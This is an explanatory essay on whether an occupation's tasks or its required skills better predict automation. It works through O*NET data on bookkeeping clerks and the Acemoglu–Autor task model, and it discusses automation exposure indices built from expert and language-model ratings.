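# Do Tasks or Skills Determine Which Jobs Can Be Automated? The Argument from Acemoglu and Autor and What It Means for Occupational Automation Scores

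## What are tasks, skills and automation scores?

An automation score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how much of an occupation's work machines could do. Economists, governments and international bodies use these scores to judge which workers a new technology is likely to affect. Some researchers produce the score by judging whether a machine could do each of the tasks that people in the occupation carry out. Others judge how well machines replicate the skills and abilities the occupation requires. The two methods can give different scores for the same occupation, and researchers disagree about which is the better guide.

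### Tasks, skills and occupations

A bookkeeper records invoices, reconciles the firm's ledger with its bank statement, calculates the interest due on a loan, runs the payroll and answers suppliers who call about late payments. Each activity gives the firm something it wants, such as a ledger that agrees with the bank statement or a supplier who knows when the money will come. The bookkeeper is also good with numbers, can read a contract and stays patient on the phone. These abilities belong to the bookkeeper, who has them even when there is no work to do.

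Daron Acemoglu and David Autor built a theory of the labor market on the distinction between tasks and skills in 2011. They define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capability for performing various tasks. Skills produce output only when workers apply them to tasks. The distinction matters when tasks can move between groups of workers, to another country, or to a machine. If people with a given skill always did the same tasks, a list of skills and a list of tasks would be interchangeable. Economists call this kind of theory a task model. In a task model, production requires many tasks, and firms can assign each one to workers with different skills or to capital (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025, *Tasks at Work*).

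*A unified conceptual framework of tasks, skills and competences* (Rodrigues, Fernández-Macías and Sostero, 2021) describes tasks and skills as two sides of a market. Employers demand tasks, which are things done, and workers supply skills, which are capacities that exist whether or not anyone is using them. The International Labour Organization similarly defines a skill as the ability to carry out the tasks and duties of a job.

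Some agencies distinguish skills from abilities. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses "skill" only for capacities that people develop through education, training or experience and can use in many occupations, according to *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Abilities are more lasting. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), the manual to the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes them as natural talents and capabilities that affect how well someone can perform work. Under this distinction, a bookkeeping clerk's critical thinking and writing are skills, while good near vision and quickness with numbers are abilities. Acemoglu and Autor's "skill" is broad enough to include both.

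An occupation is a category of jobs with similar tasks. A job is one position with one employer, and people in the occupation of bookkeeping clerk may have "accounts payable clerk" or "accounting technician" on their contracts. Because employers hire one person to do a combination of tasks, economists often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They call the tasks in the bundle, with the weight of each, the occupation's task content. This view is useful for studying automation because a machine may take over some tasks and leave the rest. For example, accounting software began to add up the columns, but bookkeepers still telephoned customers.

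Rodrigues and colleagues concede that how finely to divide work into tasks is an arbitrary choice that depends on the purpose of the research. Writing an e-mail can be a task, and so can managing a firm's correspondence, which includes writing many e-mails. Autor and Handel (2009), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, found that job tasks vary substantially within occupations as well as between them, and that the differences help predict which workers in the same occupation earn more. A score for "bookkeepers" is therefore a score for a typical bookkeeper, and may not fit any actual one.

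### What O*NET records

Most automation scores of either sort draw on O*NET. The current release, 31.0, came out in August 2026 and contains 18,838 task statements for just over 900 occupations, about twenty each. Its *Task Statements* file links each task to exactly one occupation. Workers in the occupation, or experts on it, rate its tasks for importance, relevance and frequency.

Occupations share a hierarchy of work activities that sits above their individual tasks. Analysts link tasks to 2,087 detailed activities, then group these into 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information". The phrase "Maintain inventory records" appears both as a task specific to bookkeeping clerks and as a detailed activity that can apply to any occupation that keeps stock.

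O*NET keeps skills and abilities in separate files. It lists 52 abilities and 35 skills, which its developers have divided since May 2026 into ten "essential" and 25 "transferable" skills. For each occupation, a panel of analysts gives every skill and ability two ratings. Importance is how much the skill or ability matters to the work, and level is how much of it the work requires. Mathematics matters to both a bookkeeper and an actuary, but the actuary needs much more of it. The analysts give these ratings once, for the occupation as a whole.

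O*NET's entries for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an occupation that employed about 1.6 million people in the United States in 2024, show how this works. The website converts the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of entry | Shared between occupations? | Who rates it | Some of the bookkeeping clerk's entries, with importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | No | Workers or occupational experts | Check figures, postings and documents (92); receive, record and bank cash, checks and vouchers (87); perform financial calculations (83); reconcile or report discrepancies (82) |
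| General work activities | Yes | Workers or occupational experts | Working with computers (87); getting information (82); processing information (68) |
| Skills | Yes | Analysts | Mathematics (60); reading comprehension (56); active listening (56); service orientation (47); programming (10) |
| Abilities | Yes | Analysts | Oral comprehension (75); mathematical reasoning (72); near vision (72); finger dexterity (38) |

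A reader could guess the occupation immediately from the task entries alone, but would find it harder from the skill entries. Mathematics ranks highest among the skills, but active listening, critical thinking and reading comprehension are close behind, and these would fit many office jobs. The single figure of 60 for mathematics also doesn't show whether the worker uses it to calculate interest, trace a discrepancy or both.

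O*NET connects the two halves of its record only loosely. A panel of psychologists drew up 381 links between abilities and general work activities, and analysts use these links when they rate an occupation's abilities. Oral comprehension, for instance, is linked to getting information and to processing it. Similar files link skills to general activities, but no file links a skill directly to a task. To find out which skills a bookkeeper needs for reconciling accounts, a researcher has to trace the task through the detailed and intermediate activities to a general one, such as "Processing Information", which covers much more than reconciling accounts.

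O*NET's task lists also include tasks that many workers in an occupation don't do. O*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67 percent of the workers surveyed say it is relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. It calls the rest "supplemental". The bookkeeping clerk has 13 core tasks and 15 supplemental ones. All 15 supplemental tasks meet the importance threshold, so they must have missed the one for relevance. Preparing the payroll scores 93 for importance, more than all but one of the core tasks, yet fewer than 67 percent of the clerks surveyed said it was relevant to their job. This is the variation within occupations that Autor and Handel found. A researcher who weights tasks by importance alone will therefore give payroll a large weight in the automation score for bookkeeping clerks, even though many of them never do it.

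### How researchers build a score

Nearly every automation score follows the same general recipe. The researcher chooses a unit, rates each unit against what machines can do, weights it by its place in the occupation, and adds up. For a task-based score this gives

$$T_k = \sum_{i \in k} w_{k,i}\, m_i ,$$

where *k* is the occupation, *i* is one of its tasks, *m* is the rating of how far a machine could do that task, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A skill-based score in its simplest form looks almost the same:

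$$S_k = \sum_{j} v_{k,j}\, c_j .$$

Now *j* is a skill or ability, *c* is the rating of how well machines replicate it, and *v* is the weight that the skill carries in the occupation. (Some skill-based scores replace the sum with a statistical model or a rule about particular skills, but they still move from skills to occupations.)

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) give a recent example of the task version in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. They had seven language models judge whether access to a current AI system could at least halve the time each task in O*NET takes, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system would be enough, ½ if the saving would need further software, access to a firm's internal systems or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then weight each task's score by the task's estimated share of working time and add up the results for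 each occupation. Every step involves a choice that could have been made differently. The ½ is a convention, and they acknowledge that no data can settle what it should be. Other researchers have based the weights on the distinction between core and supplemental tasks, or have asked a language model to estimate how long each task takes.

A small calculation with the bookkeeping clerk's entries makes the difference between the two units easier to see. Suppose a rater looks at three tasks and decides that software can do financial calculations (1), can do half of what is needed to reconcile discrepancies (½), and cannot bank cash and checks (0). With O*NET's importance figures as weights, the score is

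$$\frac{83 \times 1 + 82 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 87 \times 0}{83 + 82 + 87} \approx 0.49 .$$

Suppose the rater looks instead at three skills, and decides that software can replicate mathematics (1) and reading comprehension (1) but not service orientation, O*NET's name for actively looking for ways to help people (0). The score becomes

$$\frac{60 \times 1 + 56 \times 1 + 47 \times 0}{60 + 56 + 47} \approx 0.71 .$$

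The ratings are invented, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.71 is not meaningful. The calculations differ mainly in the question the rater had to answer. In the first, the rater judged whether a machine can reconcile these accounts or take this cash to the bank. In the second, the rater judged whether a machine can do mathematics in general, and the calculation then applied that answer to the bookkeeper using a rating of how important mathematics is to the job.

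The choice of unit also determines how many such judgments about machines a score requires. Rating tasks takes nearly nineteen thousand, while rating skills and abilities takes only 87, which can be reused for every occupation because only the weights change. But under the simple formula, two occupations with the same skill ratings must receive the same score, even if the people in them do different tasks. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether a machine's having a skill is good evidence that it can do the tasks for which people use that skill.

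### What a score measures

Readers often take a high score to mean that jobs will disappear, and the vocabulary of the field encourages the confusion. Four terms need keeping apart:

- *Automatability* is whether a machine could perform a task or an occupation, leaving aside whether anyone will use it to do so.
- *Exposure* is the extent to which a technology could perform or speed up an occupation's work, so that a tool which halves the time a bookkeeper spends on reconciliation counts even if the bookkeeper stays at the desk.
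- *Adoption* is the actual use of the technology by firms and workers.
- *Displacement* is the loss of work that people suffer when machines do what they used to do.

Firms don't always automate the tasks they could, and automating a task doesn't always eliminate jobs. A firm may leave an automatable task to its staff because the software costs too much or because nobody has connected it to the firm's records. If the firm does adopt the software, it may give its bookkeepers other work or take on more clients. Mouchel and colleagues therefore warn that their index does not measure the share of an occupation that machines will take over, and that exposure does not show adoption or predict wages.

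Adoption of automation can vary widely within an occupation, as it does in bookkeeping. O*NET asks workers how automated their job is. Among bookkeeping clerks, 21 percent answered "highly automated", 35 percent answered "not at all automated", and the rest fell in between. These are impressions, and two clerks with the same software might well answer differently. Still, the spread is wide for people who share one occupational code and therefore one automation score.

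The distinction affects what counts as evidence for a score. Some researchers measure capability by asking what a system could help with, and others measure use, for example by matching people's conversations with an AI model to O*NET tasks. Capability measures can overstate what current systems do in real workplaces, while use measures can understate it because workers may rely heavily on another company's model or on specialized software that the researcher cannot observe.

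### Two answers

One answer is that a job's task content determines whether machines can do it. Output comes from tasks, so the question is whether a machine can perform the job's particular tasks under the conditions in which people now perform them. On this view, a list of the skills that machines have mastered does not settle the question, because a person and a machine may do the same task in quite different ways, and a machine that matches people on a skill may still fail at a task that requires it.

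The other answer is that skills are the better guide to which jobs can be automated, or at least a sufficient one. Thousands of tasks draw on a few dozen skills and abilities, so a machine that acquires one of these should become able to do many tasks at once, including some that no database has listed yet. People who favor this answer can accept Acemoglu and Autor's definitions. They disagree with the other side about whether knowing which skills an occupation requires, and which of those skills machines can replicate, is enough to tell how much of the occupation's work machines could do.

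## What did Acemoglu and Autor argue?

Acemoglu and Autor (2011) wrote *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* to explain changes in American wages and jobs that labor economists' usual theory could not account for. They did not set out to score occupations. The usual theory had no way to represent a machine taking over part of a worker's job, so they separated skills from tasks.

### The canonical model

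Acemoglu and Autor call the usual theory the canonical model. It has two groups of workers, high skill and low skill, whom economists generally identify with people who have and have not been to college. Together they produce the economy's output:

$$Y = \left[(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (A_H H)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*L* and *H* are the quantities of low-skill and high-skill labor, the *A* terms are the productivity of each group, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute one group for the other. Most estimates of σ lie between 1.4 and 2. Each group has a single fixed role, so the same formula would describe an economy in which low-skill workers make one good, high-skill workers make another, and no one switches between them.

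The relative wage of the two groups follows from it:

$$\ln\frac{w_H}{w_L} = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{A_H}{A_L} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{H}{L}$$

When σ is above 1, technology that favors high-skill workers raises their relative wage, and a larger supply of graduates lowers it. Economists call this the race between education and technology. In 1992, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated that the wage of college workers relative to high-school workers would rise by about 2.7 percent a year if the ratio of college to high-school workers stayed the same. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in that ratio would lower the relative wage by about 6 percent.

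Applied to later data, the canonical model implied that growth in the demand for college workers had slowed in the 1990s, which Acemoglu and Autor found hard to reconcile with common intuitions about technology in that decade. The model also had a more basic problem with wage levels. An increase in either *A* term raises the wages of both groups, so technological progress of any kind should leave both better off. Yet the real earnings of less educated American men had been falling for much of the previous three decades.

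The pattern of employment was also hard to explain with the canonical model. Jobs had grown at the top of the wage scale, in professional, managerial and technical work, and at the bottom, in services such as cleaning and personal care. The clerical and production jobs in between had shrunk as a share of the total. Workers with a mid-level education were moving into service jobs that less educated people had traditionally done. The model has only two skill groups, so it cannot represent a shrinking middle. It also does not distinguish skills from occupations, so economists cannot use it to study why people with the same skills have started doing different work.

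The canonical model also cannot represent a machine that replaces a worker. If a firm buys software that does the bookkeeper's sums, the purchase can appear only as an increase in one of the *A* terms, which means that workers have become more productive.

### The routine-task hypothesis

Acemoglu and Autor took their account of what computers do from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. The three argued that computers can cheaply carry out any activity that people can write down as step-by-step instructions. They called these activities routine tasks, and included both office work, such as calculating and filing, and repetitive production work. Computers substitute for workers in these tasks. They make workers more productive in problem-solving and complex communication, because a person who interprets figures benefits when the figures cost less to produce.

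Much manual work fit neither description. A janitor mopping a floor has to see obstacles and move around them, and programmers in 2003 could not write instructions for that. The task was therefore nonroutine, even if the janitor found it dull.

A bookkeeper does a routine task when calculating the interest on a loan and a nonroutine one when calming a supplier who has waited three months for payment. Clerical and production jobs paid middling wages and consisted largely of routine tasks, so the hypothesis explains why the share of middle-wage jobs shrank.

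Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo credit the 2003 paper with the first systematic use of tasks to analyze inequality. But its model had only three kinds of task. Acemoglu and Autor wanted a model in which the division of work between groups of workers, or between people and machines, could change. They adapted an older theory of international trade, in which countries divide up a long list of goods according to what each produces relatively cheaply. They replaced the countries with groups of workers and the goods with tasks.

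### How the 2011 model works

Imagine every task in the economy placed on a line from 0 to 1, with the simplest at the left and the most complex at the right. Each point *i* on the line is a task, and *y(i)* is how much of it gets done. The economy combines all of them into a single final good:

$$Y = \exp\left[\int_0^1 \ln y(i)\, di\right]$$

Under this formula, output is zero if any range of tasks goes undone. The formula also implies that producers of the final good spend the same amount on every task, so if a task becomes cheaper, they buy proportionately more of it.

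Low, medium and high skill workers can all do any task, and so in principle can capital, which here means machines and software:

$$y(i) = A_L\alpha_L(i)l(i) + A_M\alpha_M(i)m(i) + A_H\alpha_H(i)h(i) + A_K\alpha_K(i)k(i)$$

*l(i)*, *m(i)*, *h(i)* and *k(i)* are the amounts of each kind of labor and of capital used in task *i*. The *A* terms are general productivity, as in the canonical model, and a rise in one makes a group more productive at every task. The α terms, which are not in the canonical model, give each group's productivity at each task. For capital, this is the machine productivity schedule, α_K(i), which is zero for tasks that machines cannot do.

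The plus signs mean that any of the four could do a given task alone, so the choice among them depends only on cost. Workers and machines are therefore perfect substitutes within a single task, but not across the economy, because each is relatively better at different tasks.

Acemoglu and Autor's one assumption about the workers is that the ratios α_L(i)/α_M(i) and α_M(i)/α_H(i) both fall as *i* rises, so the more skilled group's advantage grows with the complexity of the task. High skill workers may well be better at every task, but the argument depends on where their advantage is largest.

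Under the principle of comparative advantage, each task goes to the worker who can do it at the lowest cost. Suppose a medium skill worker earns $20 an hour and can process 10 payments or settle 2 disputed bills in that time, while a high skill worker earns $40 an hour and can process 12 payments or settle 6 disputes. A payment then costs $2.00 with the medium skill worker and $3.33 with the high skill worker, while a dispute costs $10.00 with the medium skill worker and $6.67 with the high skill worker. The firm therefore gives the disputes to the high skill worker and the payments to the medium skill worker, even though the medium skill worker is slower at processing them.

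Across the whole line, this sorting produces two thresholds, *I_L* and *I_H*. Low skill workers do all the tasks to the left of *I_L*, medium skill workers do those between the thresholds, and high skill workers do the rest. At each threshold the two neighboring groups cost exactly the same. Because every task receives the same spending, a group's share of total income equals the share of the line it occupies, and relative wages follow from the thresholds and the size of each group:

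$$\frac{w_H}{w_M} = \frac{1-I_H}{I_H-I_L}\cdot\frac{M}{H}, \qquad \frac{w_M}{w_L} = \frac{I_H-I_L}{I_L}\cdot\frac{L}{M}$$

Market forces set the thresholds, so better technology for one group of workers can hurt another even if machines take over no tasks. If *A_H* rises, high skill workers become cheaper for tasks just below *I_H* and take them over, leaving medium skill workers with a smaller range of tasks. If medium skill workers cannot profitably move into simpler tasks, their real wages may fall, which could not happen in the canonical model.

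### Machines in the middle

Up to this point Acemoglu and Autor have set α_K(i) to zero for every task. They then let it rise over one interval, from *I′* to *I″*, somewhere inside the medium skill range. Capital is available at a fixed price *r*, and machines take over task *i* when they cost less per unit than any of the three groups of workers:

$$\frac{r}{A_K\alpha_K(i)} < \min\left\{\frac{w_L}{A_L\alpha_L(i)},\ \frac{w_M}{A_M\alpha_M(i)},\ \frac{w_H}{A_H\alpha_H(i)}\right\}$$

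Whether this condition holds depends on wages as well as on what the machine can do. Nissan used industrial robots extensively when it built cars in Japan but much more sparingly in India, where labor was cheap, although similar robots were available in both countries.

In Proposition 3, after medium skill workers lose the interval, they take over some of the simplest tasks that high skill workers used to do and some of the most complex ones that low skill workers used to do, so *I_H* rises and *I_L* falls. Medium skill workers therefore move into formerly low skill jobs, as moderately educated Americans had been moving into service work.

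Proposition 4 deals with relative wages. The wage of medium skill workers falls relative to both other groups. Whether high skill workers gain or lose relative to low skill workers depends on where the displaced workers can go. If they are closer substitutes for low skill workers, most of them move down the line, where they compete with low skill workers and hold down their wages. Acemoglu and Autor thought this the more plausible case for the United States. Formally, the high-to-low wage ratio rises if

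$$|\beta_L'(I_L)\,I_L| < |\beta_H'(I_H)(1-I_H)|,$$

where β_L is the logarithm of α_L/α_M and β_H the logarithm of α_M/α_H. A small slope β′ means that neighboring groups differ little in relative productivity near the threshold, so that work passes easily between them.

A worked example makes both propositions concrete. Take equal numbers of low, medium and high skill workers and thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3. Each group occupies a third of the line, so all wages are equal. Now machines take over tasks amounting to 0.10 of the line, all within the medium skill third. The result depends on how readily workers can change tasks:

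| Case | Low skill | Medium skill | Machines | High skill | High-to-medium wage ratio | High-to-low wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No tasks move between groups | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Some tasks move at both thresholds | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Tasks move only at the lower threshold | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
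| Workers are equally good at all tasks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If no tasks are reallocated between groups, medium skill workers are confined to the 0.233 of the line that is left to them. Each remaining task then has 43 percent more of them than before, and the high-to-medium wage ratio rises to 0.333/0.233, or about 1.43. If all workers are interchangeable, they spread evenly over the remaining 0.90 and no group's wages fall relative to another's. Any real economy should lie between these extremes, since Acemoglu and Autor assume that the groups differ but that work can pass between them.

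These are relative wages. The machines also raise total output, which pushes all wages up. In the 1.43 case, medium skill workers would still be poorer in absolute terms unless output grew by more than 43 percent. Labor as a whole receives 90 percent of income instead of all of it.

Nobody's skills changed in this example, and medium skill workers remained as productive at every task as before. Their relative wage fell because machines became a cheap way to do some of the tasks they used to do, and how far it fell depended on which other tasks they could move to.

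Acemoglu and Autor get the same result for offshoring. If workers in another country can do the tasks between *I′* and *I″* more cheaply, the thresholds and relative wages move just as they do with machines. In their framework, domestic workers, foreign workers and machines all compete to supply tasks.

### What the chapter claims about skills

Two of Acemoglu and Autor's claims bear directly on automation scores. They start from the definition that workers apply skills to tasks, and tasks produce output. They also thought, on empirical grounds, that the tasks most open to machines "in the current era" were the routine ones. The equations don't require this, since machines can take tasks from any of the three skill groups. Acemoglu and Autor placed the interval of automated tasks in the middle because of the evidence on clerical and production work. A reader who thinks that machines are now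 moving into complex tasks can shift the interval toward those tasks and keep the rest of the model.

The model implies a problem with scoring work by skill. Two medium-skill workers can have the same skill and earn the same wage while one does a task inside the interval and the other does a task just outside it. A machine can take over only the first worker's task, but a score based on skill group alone would be the same for both.

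But "skill" in the chapter means one of three levels. O*NET's list of 35 skills and 52 abilities is much finer, and it might distinguish two medium-skill tasks if one needs finger dexterity and the other mathematical reasoning. With a long enough list of skills, perhaps every difference in α_K(i) would correspond to some difference in the skills that the tasks require. Acemoglu and Autor do not consider this possibility. They treat α_K(i) as given and do not ask what determines a machine's productivity at a task, so someone could accept every equation in the chapter and still try to estimate α_K(i) from a list of machine skills.

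Acemoglu and Autor also did not test any skill-based score. Their statistical work grouped Americans by sex, education, age and region, recorded how far each group specialized in routine, abstract or manual work in 1959, and tested whether that specialization predicted the group's later wage growth. This tested whether wages rise and fall with the market value of the tasks workers do, but it did not compare two ways of predicting which tasks machines will be able to do.

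### How the framework has changed

Acemoglu has since restated the theory with Fredric Kong and Pascual Restrepo. The newer version allows any number of worker groups and does not require them to be ranked from less to more skilled on a single scale of complexity. For example, one group may be relatively good at welding and another at nursing.

Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish more carefully between kinds of technology. A better drill makes workers more productive only at drilling. New inventory software may replace older software without affecting anyone's job. They use "automation" only for cases where equipment or algorithms take over tasks that people were doing. Unlike the 2011 model, theirs also allows technology to create new tasks for people, such as the technical work that grew up around computer-aided design. New tasks raise wages and labor's share of income. Automation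 always lowers labor's share, and it may lower the wages of the workers it displaces.

The movement of displaced workers into other people's tasks is now called "ripple effects". The propagation matrix records how strongly a shock to one group's tasks affects the wages of every other group that competes with it. Acemoglu and colleagues introduce these ideas with a "no-ripples economy", in which work cannot pass between groups. This corresponds to the 1.43 row in the table above.

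They apply the theory to data on 500 groups of American workers and find that automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups from 1980 to 2016. For skill-based scores, how they form the groups matters more than the estimate. Each "skill group" consists of people who share an education level, gender, age, race and place of birth (the United States or abroad). This is a sensible way to find workers who compete for the same tasks, but it indicates even less than the three skill levels used in 2011 about whether a person can do mathematics or has steady hands. The restated theory, like the original, therefore does not test skill-based scores.

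### Who drew the inference?

Acemoglu and Autor did not write that a job's task content, rather than the list of skills a machine can perform, determines what machines can automate. Many people now take this as the lesson of the task model, but some of the later research that might be expected to infer it from Acemoglu and Autor does not.

*Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, a 2018 study, asked more than 150 specialists in machine learning, robotics and automation whether existing technology could do particular tasks, and collected over 4,500 answers. It contrasts this approach with earlier frameworks based on "types" of occupations and the skills they require, which it calls useful. Its examples of those frameworks include work by Autor and by Acemoglu and Restrepo, even though Acemoglu and Autor had insisted on the difference between skills and tasks. The study's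 objection seems to be that categories such as "routine" and "manual" are too broad. That is an argument for rating tasks in finer detail, and it would apply to a coarse task-based score as much as to a skill-based one.

Lassébie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, move in the opposite direction. They asked AI experts to rate how far machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities, then linked the answers to occupations through O*NET. They say that rating skills and abilities instead of whole occupations allows "a direct assessment of the share of highly automatable and bottleneck tasks". They report that in the occupations at highest risk only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable, and they conclude that technology will replace workers for several tasks while the jobs themselves survive.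 Under Acemoglu and Autor's definitions, drawing a conclusion about tasks from shares of skills needs an argument, because machines that can replicate a quarter of a job's skills may not be able to do a quarter of its tasks. They could do none of the tasks if each one requires at least one of the remaining skills, or most of the tasks if most require only the skills machines can replicate.

In *Automation and the changing nature of work*, Josten and Lordan (2022) looked for the O*NET skills and abilities that best predicted whether an occupation was classified as automatable, using a classification they had earlier built from patents and news reports. They do not cite the 2011 chapter, but they address the task-based argument as made by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who had objected that judging whole occupations instead of their tasks overstates the risk of automation.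 Josten and Lordan present their analysis as a reply to this criticism, since it also breaks occupations down into components.

Both of these papers compare whole occupations with their component parts, and both count skills among the parts. That framing hides Acemoglu and Autor's distinction between tasks and skills, but the distinction reappears indirectly when Josten and Lordan explain their results. They found, for example, that jobs requiring finger dexterity tended to be automatable, while jobs requiring arm-hand steadiness, which O*NET puts in the same family of abilities, tended not to be. They saw a pattern in which an ability is automatable if it involves an action that is repeatable or follows some logic. This is very nearly the 2003 definition of a routine task, applied to an ability. But people use finger dexterity both for repetitive actions, such as fitting identical parts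 on an assembly line, and for actions that don't repeat, such as untangling a necklace.

In Acemoglu and Autor's model, automation depends on how productive a machine is at each task relative to its cost. This is an argument against skill-based scores only if a machine's productivity at a task cannot be worked out from how well it replicates the skills people use to do it. Acemoglu and Autor did not supply that premise, and economic theory alone cannot establish it because it is a claim about machines.

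## Why might a machine's skills not tell us which tasks it can take over?

To get from Acemoglu and Autor's theory to a conclusion about automation scores, one needs three premises:

1. A machine takes over work by doing tasks, because tasks produce output.
2. Whether it can do task *i* depends on its productivity at that task, α_K(i).
3. The human skills that task *i* requires do not settle the value of α_K(i).

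If all three premises are true, a list of the skills that machines can replicate is not enough to determine which tasks they can do. Only the first two premises come from the 2011 model, because Acemoglu and Autor define α_K(i) for each task and let it take any shape, whether or not it follows from human skills.

### When would skills be enough?

A researcher who scores occupations by skill has to reject the third premise. Let *s(i)* be the level of each human skill and ability that task *i* requires, and let *c* be the ratings of how well machines replicate each one. The researcher then assumes that some function *f*, the same for every task, gives

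$$\alpha_K(i) = f\big(s(i),\, c\big).$$

For a given state of technology, this amounts to a claim about pairs of tasks:

$$s(i) = s(i') \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_K(i) = \alpha_K(i').$$

If two tasks require the same skills from a person, a machine must be equally productive at both. The function *f* could be a weighted sum or a rule under which one missing skill blocks the whole task.

The condition would hold for a machine that had skills in the form people have them, and so could do whatever a person with those skills could do. It would also hold if tasks that need the same skills were alike in everything else that affects whether a machine can do them. Lengthening the list of skills until no two tasks share the same requirements would also make it hold, for example by listing "skill at reconciling accounts" and "skill at banking checks" separately, but the skill-based score would then in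 effect be a task-based score. The condition is interesting only for a short list, such as O*NET's 87 skills and abilities.

Few people would claim that a machine's productivity in a task depends only on the skills the task requires and the skills the machine has. A more reasonable version adds an error term, α_K(i) = f(s(i), c) + ε(i), and relies on the errors to cancel when the researcher averages over an occupation. Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks and each error has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, which is probably small enough to accept. If the errors of any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.72σ, and averaging helps very little. The errors therefore matter most when they are correlated within an occupation, and they probably are. Most of a plumber's tasks,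 for example, share the difficulty of working in cramped and unfamiliar houses.

### Doing the task without the skill

When airline agents assign seats and print boarding passes, they listen to passengers, read their documents and try to stay polite. A check-in kiosk does the same work with none of these skills, because the airline replaced the conversation with a menu and left the typing to the passenger. Before machines could understand speech, a rater who judged the task by that skill would have wrongly concluded that it was safe from automation.

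A machine can use a different method from a person without causing this problem. A calculator doesn't add the way a person does, but it gets the same answers, so a rater who says that machines can replicate arithmetic will be right about sums in any occupation. The condition fails when a machine can do a task without the skill a person would need for it.

People who rate tasks can also be wrong about how machines will come to do them. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2013 estimates of automation risk are widely cited, expected computerization to depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that later developments overturned that prediction, above all the switch to systems that learn from large amounts of unlabeled data. A rater who had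 judged tasks one by one on the same assumption would have made the same mistake.

### What is hard for a machine?

Mopping a floor can feel routine to a janitor without being routine for a machine. Autor and Handel encountered this difference when they tried to measure routine work in a survey, an attempt Autor later called naive. They asked people how much of their workday involved short, repetitive tasks. Managers and professionals reported little, but cleaners, security guards and food service workers reported about as much as clerical workers did, and transportation workers reported substantially more. The question was meant to identify work that computers could do, but respondents reported which work felt repetitive to them.

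The best-known generalization about such mismatches is Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more recent pair of examples. Computers could already multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, a task people find very hard to do in their heads, but they couldn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

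Erdil also offers what he calls a speculative explanation. He estimates that current AI systems use at least as much computation as a human brain and learn from far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. Evolution should have improved those algorithms most for very old abilities that mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Mathematics is too recent for evolution to have improved our ability at it much. People vary little in the old abilities because evolution has made nearly everyone good at them, so these abilities seem easy. Erdil concludes that machines should be able to do a task sooner when the gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training is wider.

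Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this idea into a score. He had three language models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four properties, with 2 the most automatable:

| Property | What earns a 2 | Example of a 2 | Example of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Trained professionals differ widely in how well they do it | Developing trading strategies | Drawing blood |
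| Data abundance | Many digital examples exist | Debugging software | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound |
| Tacit knowledge | Beginners can do it by following clear procedures | Entering data from paper forms | Inspecting event facilities |
| Algorithmic efficiency gap | The human brain has little advantage | Writing software documentation | Repairing plumbing |

The score for occupation *j* is the average of the four ratings over its tasks, with core tasks counting double:

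$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\,(PV_i + DA_i + TK_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Management, science and other technical occupations ranked as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, while riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom.

The index tests the third premise less directly than it first appears to. Performance variance and tacit knowledge describe workers, since the raters had to consider how much professionals differ and how senior they need to be. The efficiency gap covers physical manipulation, social and emotional processing, creativity and common sense, which is close to a list of human skills applied one task at a time. Schaal also found that the tacit-knowledge ratings tended to fall as the other three rose, so the index, which weights all four equally, averages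 ratings that partly offset each other. No human raters checked the results, and Schaal did not compare them with how well machines do the tasks. The index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one, but that one also relied on a language model's ratings of O*NET tasks.

Data abundance, by contrast, has little to do with the worker. Translating from a language with few digital texts takes much the same skills as translating from Spanish, but a language model has far less text to learn from in the first case. In the notation above, the two tasks have nearly the same *s(i)* but substantially different α_K(i). This seems to me a cleaner counterexample to the condition than the cases usually cited for Moravec's paradox.

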